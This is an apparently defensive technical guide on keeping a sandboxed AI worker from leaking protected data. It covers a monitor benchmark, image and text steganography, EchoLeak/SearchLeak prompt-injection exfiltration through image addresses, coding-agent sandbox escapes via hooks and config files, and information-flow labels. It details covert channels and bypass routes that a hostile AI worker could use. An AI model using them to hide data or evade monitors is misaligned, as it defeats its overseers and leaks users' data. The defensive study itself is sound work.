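| Order of JSON keys | Closed | Closed |
| Number of spaces | Open | Closed |
| Repeated punctuation | Open | Closed |
| Choice of synonyms | Open | Closed |
| Base64 text | Open | Closed |
| Time between messages | Not applied | Closed |

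The default mode flagged every message that used one of the open channels, but the secret still got through in full. An export gate should hold flagged files for review instead of releasing them.

Closing the timing channel required releasing messages at fixed intervals. Rounding the send times left about a fifth of the channel open.

In a separate test with 40 trials per channel, the semantic scrambler left the receiver guessing at data hidden in contractions, the choice of active or passive voice, and two codes based on synonyms, all of which the scrambler's rules cover. A worker could also hide data in the order of its arguments or the examples it picks, and no finite list of rules will cover every such choice. The LLM scrambler might remove more of them, but Metere left it out of the benchmark because it needs a live model and its results vary. If the model is unavailable, the text goes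 through without rephrasing, so an export gate that relies on this stage should block the text when that happens.

This benchmark can give a perfect score even when no useful message arrives. When the monitor cancels a message, the decoder receives an empty one, so a filter that blocked everything would also score 100%. The canonicalizer also loses information in some languages, as the Persian and Russian examples show.

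The evidence is also rather thin. Metere works for Enclawed, which makes the monitor, and tested it only against his own encoders, with 20 trials for each main text result. The paper contradicts itself in places. It describes the canonicalizer as standardising spaces and being on by default, but reports that the channel using spaces was fully open by default. It also gives an average reduction of 60.2% for the default mode, but five of the nine channels with a published default result were closed, which is 56%. An owner should have someone outside Enclawed repeat the tests with new encoders before relying on the figures.

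### Images and sound

For images, Metere's monitor reduces the number of possible red, green and blue values in each pixel from 256 to 64, spaced about four apart. Metere hid a secret in either the lowest or the second-lowest bit of the blue values in a 128×128-pixel test picture, then measured how much of it a receiver could recover. A receiver who guesses gets 50% of the bits right.

| Levels per colour channel | Lowest bit recovered | Second-lowest bit recovered | Largest change, out of 255 |
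|---|---|---|---|
| 256, no defence | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| 255 | 99.4% | 99.3% | 1 |
| 128 | 50.0% | 100% | 1 |
| 64, the default | 50.6% | 50.0% | 2 |
| 32 | 50.8% | 51.3% | 4 |
| 16 | 52.4% | 52.5% | 8 |

If the monitor reduces each colour value to 128 levels, an attacker who knows about the defence can hide data one bit higher. Reducing the values to 64 levels stops the attacker from using either bit, and most people would not notice the change. Cleaning only some of the values doesn't work. When the monitor reduced one randomly chosen colour per pixel to 128 levels, the receiver still recovered 83.3% of the lowest bits.

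Metere acknowledges that the third-lowest bit remains open at the default setting. In the running example's chart, that bit alone gives an attacker 3,145,728 places to hide data. Each value can still take 64 levels, which is six bits, so an attacker who doesn't care what the chart looks like could hide about 18.9 million bits in total, more than the whole customer table. The test therefore shows only that the default stops two particular encoders, and the image can still carry hidden data.

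The paper also describes the image method inconsistently. Its overview describes a monitor that works on cyan, magenta, yellow and black, the colours used in printing, but the detailed section rejects that approach in favour of red, green and blue. Anyone who installs the software should check which method it uses.

Some channels spread hidden data across a series of images. For example, a worker can make each chart slightly lighter or darker. The monitor could remove this channel only by making all the images equally bright. Instead, it rounds each image's average brightness to one of eight levels, which limits the channel to log₂ 8 = 3 bits per image. At that rate, leaking the key takes 80 images.

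To stop a worker from hiding data in the order of several images, the monitor sorts unsigned images by their hashes. A worker could still make slightly different versions of the images until the hashes fell in the order it wanted, which should take only about 24 attempts for four images, so Metere's conclusion that sorting leaves the attacker no choice of order seems too optimistic. A manifest that fixes the order before the task starts avoids this problem.

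Other tools change pixel values in different ways. Glasswall's *Steganography smudging the invisible ink* describes how the company combined CDR with changes meant to disrupt hidden data while limiting damage to the image. In *Sanitizing Hidden Information with Diffusion Models*, Robinette, Moyer and Johnson (2023) remove hidden pictures using the type of model that generates images, and they measure both how well the hidden picture is removed and the quality of the remaining image. They tested the method on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two mainly photographic datasets. Such a method looks risky for charts and scanned documents, because a small change to a digit can make a number wrong.

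For sound, the monitor removes frequencies humans can't hear and any components far quieter than the loudest one. Recovery of a secret fell from 100% to 52.7% for ultrasonic tones and from 99.4% to 51.1% for very quiet tones. The monitor cannot filter ordinary audible sound this way without spoiling speech and music. It did stop the audible codes that Metere tried, but he does not claim that it stops audible codes in general.

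### The exemption for signed media

Reducing the quality of every image would be a problem for people who need exact ones, so Metere exempts media from trusted programs, such as a chart renderer or a speech generator. The program adds a *digital signature*, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce and that others can check. When the monitor starts, an auditor specifies which keys to accept and which kinds of media they may sign. The monitor passes a file unchanged if the signature is valid, the file's hash matches the signed one, and the auditor has allowed that kind of media; otherwise, it cleans the file.

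A separate program creates a new signing key each time a trusted producer starts and keeps the secret part out of the producer's reach. It also links the key to whoever launched the job, so that person is accountable for what the producer signs. An attacker who takes over the producer can still get anything signed until the producer restarts.

A signed image can still leak data, because the signature only shows where the image came from. A chart renderer that works correctly will draw any numbers the worker gives it, including digits of the secret key, and the signature then exempts the image from cleaning. The exemption is therefore safe only if the renderer takes its numbers from a source the worker cannot influence.

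### The report, the CSV file and the chart

The gate can write the CSV file directly from the original sales table instead of using the worker's copy, because every recipient may see the 60 rows. It writes them with fixed columns and in a fixed order. If the worker has added a useful column, such as a growth rate, the gate can calculate it itself.

Because the report needs the worker's prose, the worker submits plain text with a few permitted headings. The gate removes unusual characters, standardises the spacing and puts the text into the company template. Instead of typing figures, the worker can insert labels such as "total sales, northern region", which the gate replaces with the right number, rounded by a fixed rule. Comments, properties and hidden text never reach the recipient. The worker still chooses the words and could hide data in those choices. A report made entirely of standard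 sentences would leave far fewer choices for this, but many users would find it too limited.

The owner can either clean the worker's picture of the chart or redraw it. Cleaning means copying the pixels to a new file, dropping the metadata and reducing each colour to 64 levels. A cleaned picture can still hold up to 800,000 bits of hidden data under the 100-kilobyte size limit.

To redraw the chart, the gate accepts only a short list of settings from the worker. Suppose it offers four chart types, three ways to group the sales, two sort orders and eight colour schemes. It calculates the values from the original table and draws the picture with its own fonts, labels and scale. The worker then has 4 × 3 × 2 × 8 = 192 possible charts to choose from, which gives:

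log₂ 192 ≈ 7.6 bits

Leaking the key through these settings would take 32 charts. If the owner fixes the settings before the task, the chart carries nothing from the worker.

Redrawing loses most of this advantage if the worker supplies the numbers. If the worker can freely choose three digits for each of twelve bars, it could hide about 120 bits in the values, which is half of the key. A title written by the worker could leak even more, because 40 characters are enough to hold the whole key. The gate should calculate the values itself and choose the title from a fixed list.

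The gate can only redraw the kinds of chart that somebody has planned for. An unusual diagram needs new code, which takes time to write and adds to what the owner has to trust. Even so, redrawing seems clearly better for routine business charts, since they come in few types and the numbers already exist. Photographs and most screenshots have no table of numbers to redraw them from, so the gate can only clean them or refuse to release them.

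## Files that send data or run code after they leave

*Active content* is any part of an artifact that fetches, sends or executes something when a program opens or processes it. The program that opens a file usually has a network connection and access to the recipient's passwords and other files, none of which the sandbox had.

Suppose the gate lets a salary workbook through to the finance director, who is allowed to see every salary. If the workbook loads a picture from an outside server, opening it can send the salaries to whoever runs that server, a recipient the gate never approved. A file that runs code can do more harm because it can read things that weren't in the workspace during the task, including a key the owner removed beforehand.

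### Files that make requests

A document can contain a picture or just the picture's web address. If it has only the address, the viewing program requests the picture from that server, which can record the full address. The address can include almost any text. The 40-character key fits easily, and 2,000 characters hold ten customer records. Style sheets and fonts can work the same way, as can diagrams in SVG, a format that describes shapes in text and can refer to outside pictures. An ordinary link carries as much data but sends it only when someone clicks.

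If the whole address is in the file, the gate can at least decode it and search it for protected data. Some spreadsheet functions are harder to check because they fetch an address that the spreadsheet program builds from other cells. When the gate checks the file, it finds permitted figures and a formula, and the leak happens later on the recipient's computer. A file-size limit doesn't cap this leak, because the formula may also send figures the recipient adds later.

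Even a fixed address with no data in it tells the server's owner when somebody opened the file, and from which network.

### EchoLeak and SearchLeak

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, which answers employees' questions using their email and files. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, explains how researchers at Aim Security used the flaw to extract data by sending an employee an email containing instructions. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, it could read that email alongside internal documents and put sensitive data into the address of a picture in its answer. The employee was allowed to see the data, but the browser sent it outside when it tried to load the picture.

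Microsoft had several safeguards against this, and each relied on an assumption that proved false:

- A classifier looked for instructions aimed at an AI. The email read like a request to its human recipient.
- A filter removed outside links and pictures from Copilot's answers. It did not recognise every way of writing them that the chat page could display.
- A *content security policy*, which tells a browser where a page may load material from, allowed pictures only from approved domains. One of these hosted a Microsoft service that fetched other addresses on request, so the browser contacted Microsoft and Microsoft contacted the attacker.

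*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reports that Aim built a working attack in January 2025 and that Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May. Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that Microsoft knew of no attacks on customers.

The details of the fix are less clear. Reddy and Gujral, who worked only from public information, write that Copilot now strips embedded pictures and the overlooked kind of link from material that comes in from outside. They also mention reports of new options to restrict Copilot's outside communication. In a general account of its defences that doesn't name EchoLeak, Microsoft (2025) says that it expects some injections to succeed, so it uses rules that don't depend on the model's behaviour to block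 known ways of getting data out. It first blocked the route through pictures, after an earlier report from an outside researcher, and then the route through certain untrusted links. *Trust No AI* (2024) reports that Amazon went further with a similar flaw in its assistant Amazon Q for Business and stopped displaying links.

Microsoft also says that it looks for variants of each reported flaw, but a related one turned up in Copilot's enterprise search a year later. Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) describes an attack that needed one click on a link to a genuine Microsoft address. Phishing filters were unlikely to flag the link, according to The Next Web. Copilot then searched the victim's mail and put what it found into a picture's address. Microsoft's safeguard turned web code in an answer into harmless text, but only after Copilot had finished writing. By then the browser, which displayed the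 answer as it arrived, had already requested the picture. The content security policy failed much as it had in EchoLeak, because it allowed requests to Bing, and a Bing feature fetches pictures from addresses that users supply.

Microsoft has patched SearchLeak, though Varonis doesn't explain how. Varonis advises developers to sanitize output before anything displays it, and to treat any approved domain that fetches user-supplied URLs as a route through which data could leak.

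An export gate avoids the timing problem if it releases only finished files and nobody previews the worker's drafts in a program with network access. Approved domains are a harder problem. EchoLeak, SearchLeak and the upload from Cowork all went through an allowlisted address.

Blocking requests on the recipient's computer doesn't help if another company's server opens the file. *Compositional Threat Analysis* describes ShadowLeak, in which a hidden instruction in an email made ChatGPT's research agent send out data from the user's inbox. The paper explains that the request came from the service's servers, so the user's browser and the employer's monitoring software might not detect it. Requests triggered by an online document preview could go undetected in the same way.

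### Files that other programs run

The most familiar kind of file content that runs is a macro, a small program stored inside an office document. An AI worker that writes code can also produce less obvious kinds, such as build files, which list the commands that turn source code into a finished program, and editor settings, which can name a program for the editor to start. Another is a *hook*, a command that runs automatically when an event occurs, such as the end of an agent's turn. These less obvious kinds can all be stored in short text files that contain no protected data, so a scan for protected data won't catch them.

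In July 2026 the security firm Pillar published seven findings about four coding agents. *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026) reports that in almost every case the agent only had to write something that a trusted program outside its sandbox would later run, load or treat as safe, and did not have to break the sandbox itself.

| Product | What the sandbox design trusted | Vendor's response |
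|---|---|---|
| Cursor | Hook settings in the project | Fixed in version 3.0.0 |
| Cursor | Git settings in the project | Fixed in version 3.0.0 |
| Cursor | The project's copy of Python | Fixed |
| Codex CLI | A Git command on a "safe" list | Fixed in version 0.95.0; paid a bounty |
| Codex, Cursor and Gemini CLI | A local Docker service with wide access | Fixed |
| Antigravity | Task settings in the project | Accepted as valid, severity lowered |
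| Antigravity | Any macOS feature not on a list of banned ones | Accepted as valid, severity lowered |

The common cause is a rule that lets the agent write anything inside the project folder and nothing outside it. Programs outside the sandbox also read that folder. Cohen and colleagues therefore distinguish what an agent can run, what it can write, and what other programs later do with its files. If a design controls only the first two, the agent can still run commands through those programs with the user's full access.

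Pillar sells software that monitors these handovers, so it benefits if the problem looks large. But the vendors fixed five of the seven flaws, which is good evidence that those five were real. The other two are in Google's Antigravity, and The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them*, citing Neowin, reports that Google did not patch them. Google considered them hard to exploit because an attacker would have to deceive the user or get them to trust a malicious project. That argument seems weaker for an AI worker's deliverables, because the person who ordered the work already expects to open it.

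Cursor accepted hook settings in a format designed for Claude Code, and before version 3.0.0 it could run those hooks without dedicated approval, according to NVD's *CVE-2026-48124 Detail*. In *The hook was already in the workspace*, Cohen (2026) recommends at least an approval prompt that shows the command and the file it came from, though he prefers running hooks in the same sandbox as the agent's other commands. He also wants products to apply the same checks to settings borrowed from another product as to their own.

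Claude Code asks whether the user trusts a folder before working in it. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of code that could run before the user had answered. In the simplest case, Claude Code read a downloaded project's settings while starting up, and a hook in those settings could run. The fix in all three cases was to wait for the user to accept before reading the project's settings. Anthropic advises other developers to treat opening a project as they would a request from the internet.

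After this fix, the user's answer matters, but accepting still approves every setting in the folder, including ones the user has never looked at. *The one about AI guardrails, container escapes, and supply-chain trust* (Maher, 2026) describes research at Datadog on how settings in already trusted projects can influence a coding agent before the user types anything. A recipient who trusted a project last month may have no reason to check it again when the worker delivers an update.

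### Forbidding active formats

The simplest defence is to refuse files that can make requests or run code. This barely limits the sales task, since a plain report, a PNG chart and a CSV file provide everything the client needs.

The CSV file still needs a check, because many spreadsheet programs treat a value that starts with an equals sign as a formula. The gate should write the sales figures as numbers and refuse any text value that a spreadsheet could read as a formula. If this rule would block a real product name, the gate can put an apostrophe in front of the name instead, though some programs will then display the apostrophe.

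Other tasks lose more, since a financial model without formulas can't recalculate anything and an interactive dashboard becomes a picture. An owner who needs these features can let a trusted program add formulas from a fixed template, while the worker supplies only numbers.

A file without macros or scripts can still be unsafe if the program that opens it has a flaw. Mishcon de Reya's *Zero‑click excel bug weaponizes Copilot for data disclosure* (2026) reports that in March 2026 Microsoft fixed an Excel flaw that let code hidden in a workbook run without a click, and that AI tools such as Copilot made the risk worse. Rebuilding the workbook may remove the malicious part, but recipients still need to keep their software up to date.

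### Removing outside references

EchoLeak got past a link filter because the filter recognized only some of the link formats that the chat page displayed. Rebuilding the document from a simple format that can't contain links avoids this mismatch. The gate should embed pictures in the file, copying them from the workspace or an approved collection. It should never download them from an address the worker supplied, because the request would send out any data the worker had put in the address.

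Plain text can also become active. Email and office programs often turn anything that looks like a web address into a link, and some chat programs fetch a preview as soon as someone pastes an address. The sales report needs no web addresses, so the gate can refuse any text that contains one.

A research report usually needs links to its sources. The owner can approve a list of exact addresses beforehand, and the gate can then insert the links itself. Approving whole domains is riskier, as the Copilot cases show. The worker still chooses which links to include, so with 16 approved links in a fixed order, it can signal up to 16 bits by including or omitting each one. A bigger drawback is that the worker can't cite a useful page it found during the task until a person has approved the address.

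Reddy and Gujral compare eight defences against an attack like EchoLeak. They expect four to stop a leak that needs no click: lists of allowed addresses, a strict content security policy, human approval, and a proxy that fetches only addresses signed by a trusted program. They don't expect labelling outside text or monitoring outgoing data to be enough alone. They ran no experiments to support the comparison, although one sentence refers to "our tests". They also seem to overrate address lists, since EchoLeak got through one.

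### Viewers without network access

Recipients can open files in a viewer that runs in its own sandbox, with no access to the network, passwords or other files. If a link to a remote picture gets past the gate, the viewer can't request the picture. For a web page, a content security policy that blocks all outside material provides part of this protection, but the sandbox also confines code that exploits a flaw in the viewer.

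Such a viewer is less convenient for recipients because links and live data stop working, and editing may be awkward. The protection also ends when somebody saves a copy and opens it in an ordinary program. A company can require its own staff to use the viewer, but it can't control what its clients use. The gate therefore has to remove active content from the client's sales report before release, and the viewer helps mainly when the analyst checks the files first. If the viewer runs on a supplier's servers, the owner has to cut off network access there.

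### Blocking changes to configuration files

NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* says an agent should never change the configuration files of the programs it works with, even inside its own project. Users should have to edit these files by hand, with no option to approve the agent's change from a prompt. This is stricter than Cohen's minimum fix, which relies on a well-worded prompt. Since Claude Code users approved nearly all of its prompts, NVIDIA's rule seems safer for files that run automatically.

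NVIDIA wants the operating system to enforce such limits because an agent's own software can check the command it starts but can't control the programs that command starts. The limits should also cover instruction files for AI agents. These files contain ordinary prose, but they can influence every later agent that works on the project, and the next agent may have network access.

The rule prevents the worker from doing legitimate set-up work, such as adding an automatic test. It also depends on knowing which files count as configuration. One of Pillar's Cursor findings was a way around rules based on file paths, which worked because Git can keep its settings in a folder with an unexpected name. An export gate can avoid that guesswork if its manifest lists the few files that the task may change. If the worker turns out to need another file, the owner has to extend the list and run the task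 again.

### Treating returned files as untrusted

Some active content will probably get through, so recipients should treat the worker's files like email attachments from a stranger. They can open them on a separate machine, or under an account that holds no valuable passwords. Programs that process files automatically, such as search indexers and preview generators, need the same precautions. So do colleagues' AI assistants, because a report can contain a prompt injection. The main drawback is that moving work between machines takes time, and many people will skip that step if they have to do it every day.

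### When the deliverable is code

Code has to run to be useful, so the gate can't remove everything that executes. The table shows how each defence changes.

| Defence | Report, chart or CSV file | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Forbid active formats | Applies fully | Applies only to files beside the code, such as its manual |
| Remove outside references | Applies fully | A person has to review them, since the program may need some |
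| Viewer without a network | Works for reading | Works for reading, but tests need a sandbox |
| Block configuration changes | Rarely needed | Essential, with exceptions that a person approves |
| Treat as untrusted | Until someone has checked the file | Even after the code is in use |

Suppose the worker is asked to fix how a billing program rounds its totals. The delivery should contain a change to one source file and perhaps a new test. If it also changes the build file or adds an outside software package, the gate should hold the whole delivery. A reviewer then needs to see which commands would run, when, and on whose computer.

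The reviewer should read the code in an editor that ignores the project's settings, or inside a sandbox that the company deletes afterwards. NVIDIA recommends putting the whole editor in a sandbox, along with the hooks and tools it starts. Tests should also run in a sandbox, because they run the worker's code. Many companies test every proposed change automatically, on machines that hold passwords used to publish software. Until a reviewer has approved the worker's changes, those machines should test them without the passwords or a network connection. Tests that need an online service can use a simulated one, though it takes effort to build and may behave differently from the real one.

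Reviewers can still miss a harmful request buried in ordinary code. Once the billing program is in use, it will handle real customer records and may need a network connection. The company should let it contact only the services it needs, through accounts with no permissions beyond what the program requires. If the program only calculates totals, it needs no outside connection, and blocking all of them would make a hidden request fail even if reviewers had missed it.

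## Rules based on what the worker has read, and limits on how much it can say

After the gate removes active content and rebuilds the file, the sales report still contains sentences the worker chose. The worker can hide a message in them without making them look different from ordinary sentences, and inspection can't reveal a message hidden this way.

### Hidden messages that look like ordinary text

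*Steganography* means hiding a message inside something innocuous, so that nobody suspects there is a message at all. Schroeder de Witt, Sokota and colleagues (2022), in *Perfectly Secure Steganography Using Minimum Entropy Coupling*, use a definition that Cachin proposed in 1998. It compares how likely each text is when the sender hides nothing, written C, with how likely it is when the sender hides a message, written S. The difference between the two is their Kullback–Leibler divergence:

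D(C‖S) = Σ C(x) log₂ [C(x) / S(x)]

The sum runs over every possible text x. If the divergence is zero, every text is exactly as likely with a hidden message as without one, and Cachin calls the method perfectly secure. A detector that flags 1% of ordinary texts will then also flag 1% of texts with hidden messages, so a flag is no evidence of a hidden message. Detection is still hard when the divergence is small. At 0.1 bits, a detector that never flags an ordinary text must miss at least 2^−0.1, or about 93%, of the hidden messages.

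A simple case shows how zero is possible. Suppose a model would write "sales rose" and "sales increased" equally often. An encrypted message looks like a series of coin tosses to anyone without the key, so a sender can use the message's next bit to choose the verb, and each verb will still appear half the time.

Real word choices are rarely so even. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues use a *coupling*, which pairs message bits with words without changing how often each word appears overall. They prove that a method is perfectly secure if and only if it works this way. In their tests with models that produce text, speech and images, the measured divergence from normal output was about as small as the computer's arithmetic could represent. *A Comprehensive Survey on Linguistic Steganography* (Yan, Chu and colleagues, 2026) compares six provably secure methods for text, four of which leave the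 model's word probabilities unchanged.

How much data a text can hide depends on how unpredictable the text is. *Capacity of Steganographic Channels* (2008) derives a limit for perfectly secure methods equal to the entropy of the source. A text that leaves the sender no choices has zero entropy, so it can hide nothing. If a 500-word report averages one bit of free choice per word, it can hold 500 bits, about twice the size of the secret key. The customer table would need 32,000 such reports.

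### What these methods need

Cachin's model assumes that everyone knows the exact distribution of ordinary messages. *Constructing Perfect Steganographic Systems* (2008) relaxes this assumption for sources in which each symbol depends on a limited number of earlier ones. It also shows that some assumption about the source is unavoidable. The sender and receiver must also share a secret key. An attacker could put the key in an injected instruction, but an owner who later found the instruction would have the key too.

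A sender using a language model usually needs the model's probabilities for each next word. *STEGOGUARD-LM* (Dimgba and Williams, 2026) describes getting them either by intercepting the output while holding a copy of the model or by compromising the software that runs it. An injected prompt alone would not normally give a hosted worker access to these probabilities, but Yan and colleagues report a shift towards methods that work without them.

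Reading the message back is also unreliable. The receiver's software may split the text into different word pieces than the sender's did, which can scramble everything that follows. According to Yan and colleagues, no method yet leaves the text's distribution unchanged, recovers the message without errors and needs little computation.

The guarantee covers only detection, so an active warden may still destroy the message by rewriting the text. Comparing many reports may also help against weaker methods. *Perfectly Secure Steganography* notes that Cachin proposed less strict requirements, including one under which the divergence per symbol only has to approach zero as messages get longer. The total divergence can still grow, so a long series of reports may reveal the sender.

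### Why cleaning should not wait for an alarm

An imperfect way of hiding messages can still work if the detector is weak. Dimgba and Williams had two small language models write ordinary answers, then hid messages in the answers through the choice of synonyms. Rewriting every answer prevented full recovery of 103 out of 104 messages. Rewriting only the answers flagged by a detector set to limit false alarms prevented full recovery of just one. A more sensitive setting stopped more messages but also led to changes in 35 of 104 clean answers.

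The test used answers in which the codes were known to work, so an owner can't use it to estimate how common such messages are. Even a partly recovered message may do harm, for example if it contains part of a customer record. In a smaller test, an attacker recovered more bits by switching between codes based on whether the previous message had arrived intact, but the gain was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

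The gate should therefore clean every file, even if nothing looks suspicious. Cleaning still leaves choices that affect the meaning, such as which region the report discusses first. For these, the owner's remaining options are to stop a worker that has read protected data from writing to people who aren't allowed to have it, or to limit the number of different things the worker can say.

### Information-flow labels

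An *information-flow label* is a mark on data that records who may receive the data. Anything derived from the data also carries the label. In the running example, the label works as follows.

1. The owner labels each file. The sales table may go to the client, the analyst and the owner. The customer file and the key may go only to the owner.
2. The worker starts with an empty *context*, which is the material its model can take into account when it writes. The analyst's request goes in first. It contains nothing sensitive, so all three people may receive whatever the worker writes.
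3. The worker reads the sales table, which changes nothing because all three may have it.
4. The worker opens the customer file. A program outside its control handles all file access, records this and reduces the context's label to the owner alone.
5. Everything the worker writes from now on carries that label, including the report, the chart, its notes and any scripts.
6. The analyst asks the gate to send the report to the client. The client is not on the label, so the gate refuses.

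The rule behind steps 3 and 4 is that only people allowed to have everything the worker has read may receive what it writes:

new label = old label ∩ label of the file

The gate doesn't need to check the report for customer data. It would block a report with a record hidden in the row order just as it would block a plain copy. The drawback is that it would also block a report that contains no customer data.

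Labels also deal with the one-bit floor, where a worker signals by delivering or withholding a report. Once the worker has read the key, the gate blocks its reports to the client regardless of the key's value, so a missing report reveals nothing about that value. This holds only if the worker can't influence another worker that the gate still lets through, for instance by slowing down a machine they share.

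GitHub's rule restricting public destinations for workflows that can process private data is a simple form of labelling. In March 2026, GitHub announced plans for further policies based on whether a repository is public or private and on the role of whoever wrote the material. A label based on the writer's role records how far to trust the material rather than who may receive it. A policy that uses this label can stop a stranger's comment from steering an agent towards private files.

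### Why labels spread

A language model can use anything in its context when choosing any word, which is why the whole context is labelled even when the worker read one line of the customer file and wrote 40 paragraphs about something else. Metere argues that data comes out of a model "transformed in ways no taint engine can follow". A taint engine is software that tracks marked data through a program. His monitor doesn't track labels through the model, but marks sensitive values on the way in and looks for them on the way out. This is less restrictive than labelling the whole context, but it misses values that the worker has disguised.

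Marking the whole context avoids the need to follow the data, but the labels then spread quickly. Suppose the worker reads three files in one session:

| File it reads | Who may have the file | Who may have what the worker writes next |
|---|---|---|
| Department budget | Analyst, finance director | Analyst, finance director |
| Staffing plan | Analyst, HR manager | Analyst |
| Pay review | Finance director, HR manager | Nobody |

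Each file may go to two people, but nobody may have all three files, so the gate can't release anything the worker writes after reading the third one. The same problem builds up over time if the worker keeps notes. A note written after reading the customer file carries the owner-only label, and any later task that reads the note inherits that label. After a few weeks, the gate could refuse the output of almost every task, and staff would probably start approving exceptions without checking them.

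The simplest remedy is to give each task a *fresh context* with no notes or files from earlier tasks. The worker for the client's report then reads only the sales table, so its label stays as wide as it started. Within a task, the chart can also keep its wider label if the worker finishes it and the gate copies it before the worker opens the customer file.

A task that needs both files can use *separate workers*. One writes the client's report from the sales table, and another writes an internal note from the customer file. They must not share a folder or exchange messages, because anything the second worker sends the first would carry the customer file's narrower label.

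Sometimes the client's report needs a little information from the customer file, such as the number of customers in each of four regions. In a *narrow query*, a trusted program counts the customers and returns the four totals, so the worker never sees the records. The totals still depend on protected data, so someone has to approve giving them to the client.

### CaMeL and FIDES

Two systems from 2025 apply labels to smaller units than a whole context. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) presents CaMeL, which divides the work between two language models. The first receives only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. The second reads untrusted material, such as emails, but has no tools and can only return values to the program.

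Suppose an analyst asks CaMeL to send the sales total to the address in a client's email. The first model writes a program that finds the email, has the second model extract the address, computes the total and sends it. An interpreter runs the program and records where each value came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks these records against the security policy. An instruction in the email to attach the customer file cannot add that step, because the program was written before the email was read.

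The guarantee comes from the interpreter, so it holds even if the injected text completely fools the second model. It covers only the actions and data flows that the policy describes. An injected instruction could still make the second model return a wrong address or a misleading summary, and the policy has to catch the wrong address. CaMeL also works poorly on tasks where the next step depends on the material's content, because the first model plans without reading it.

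Debenedetti and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do office-type tasks while reading material that may contain prompt injections. CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with its guarantee in place, compared with 84% for an undefended system. The loss is modest, but the policies were ready-made, so the test leaves out much of the work an owner would have to do to write them.

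*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa et al., 2025) describes FIDES, a system whose planning model can react to results as they arrive, so it doesn't have to settle the whole plan in advance. To keep labels from spreading, FIDES can store a tool's result in a variable that the planner passes on without seeing the contents. If the next step depends on the hidden value, an isolated model can answer a narrow question about it in a fixed format, such as yes or no. FIDES checks the labels with fixed rules before it allows an action, so the check doesn't depend on the planner's behavior. Costa and colleagues also used AgentDojo and found that hiding results this way widened the range of tasks an agent could complete securely.

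Both systems check tool calls, but a worker that writes office files usually runs its own code in the sandbox. An owner can treat releasing a file as another tool call, with the file as a labelled value. The file must then carry the labels of everything the code could read, unless a trusted interpreter runs the code and tracks every value.

### Leaks through control flow and timing

Labels on individual values can miss leaks through the order of a program's steps. Suppose a program goes through the customer file and requests a public web page once for each customer with an overdue bill. The page's address contains nothing secret, so its label allows the request, but whoever runs the website can learn how many customers are overdue by counting the requests.

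CaMeL has a stricter mode for this. If a protected value decides whether or how often a block of the program runs, everything computed inside that block takes on the value's label, and the policy can then block the request. This makes labels spread faster, so more legitimate tasks fail.

Errors can leak in the same way. If the program crashes when the first character of the key is a letter, and the recipient can see that the task stopped halfway, the recipient learns something about the key. The running time may reveal how many records the program processed. A gate hides most of this from recipients if it releases nothing until a preset time, after the program has ended. It can't hide a request that the program has already sent to an outside service, so the sandbox should block such requests while the worker holds protected data.

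Labelling the whole context avoids most of these problems because the steps the worker took after reading the file don't matter. For occasional reports, that simplicity is probably worth more than the extra tasks CaMeL could complete. But an assistant that mixes public and private material all day would hardly work without finer labels.

### Release decisions

Eventually, somebody will want to send the client a fact that the label forbids sharing. That requires a decision to release it, known in computer security as *declassification*.

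A person's approval to release data should expire after a set time. The scope of the approval matters too, because a manager who approves a finished 20-page report also releases anything hidden in it. If the manager instead approves four customer counts, which trusted code then inserts into the report, the approval releases only those four numbers.

Approving specific questions is safer than approving a type of answer. If a manager agrees that the client may receive "customer counts" and lets the worker choose which ones, the worker could ask how many customers have a particular surname, or how many live at a particular address and owe money. Some of these counts identify one person. Even if every permitted question is harmless, a worker that has read the key can leak part of it through its choice of question. With 16 approved questions and one answer per report, that choice carries four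 bits. The manager should therefore fix the questions before the worker reads anything protected, and a program that takes no instructions from the worker should run them.

### Output checking in research data centres

Statistics offices have made this kind of release decision for many years. Their *secure research data centres* let approved researchers analyse confidential records, such as tax returns or hospital admissions, on a closed system. Researchers can't take anything away themselves. They submit their tables and charts to trained staff, who check whether the results could reveal something about a person or company.

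Brandt, Franconi and colleagues (2010) wrote widely used European guidance, *Guidelines for the Checking of Output Based on Microdata Research*. It includes these rules of thumb for tables:

- Each cell should rest on at least 10 people or companies.
- The largest contributor should account for no more than half of a cell's total.
- No cell should hold more than 90% of the units in its row or column, because a reader could then infer something about nearly everyone in that group.

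The first rule is a *minimum cell count*. If a region has only two customers and the report gives their combined spending, either customer can subtract its own spending and learn the other's.

The second is a *dominance rule*, which is needed even when the count is high. Suppose a region's 30 customers spent £1,000,000 in total. A hospital spent £800,000 of this, and the next largest customer spent £150,000. That customer can subtract its own spending from the total and conclude that the hospital spent at most £850,000, which is about 6% above the true figure.

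Rules applied to one table at a time miss leaks that come from combining tables. If one report counts 41 customers and another counts 40 after leaving out a single postcode, the difference describes one customer, even though both counts pass the first rule. A checker therefore needs a record of what the centre has already released. An automatic gate can keep that record more reliably than a person can, but it has more trouble working out which tables overlap.

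The guidance allows a centre either to reject everything that breaks the rules or to let a trained checker approve an exception after considering the context. A cell with eight companies may be harmless if the figures are 30 years old, while a cell with 12 may be dangerous if 11 belong to the same owner.

Checkers can mistakenly release a table that identifies someone or hold back one that was safe. Researchers complain when a safe table is held back, so the centre hears about it, but an unsafe release usually goes unnoticed unless someone exploits it. Good figures on how often trained checkers release unsafe tables therefore seem hard to find, and an owner should not assume that the rate is close to zero.

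Data centres vet and train their researchers, who can lose access or face penalties, so output checkers mainly look for accidental disclosures. Output checking works well for deciding whether a fixed query is safe to answer, but it was never meant to detect codes. A hostile AI worker could produce tables that satisfy every rule and still encode the key in its choice of which tables to submit.

### Capacity budgets

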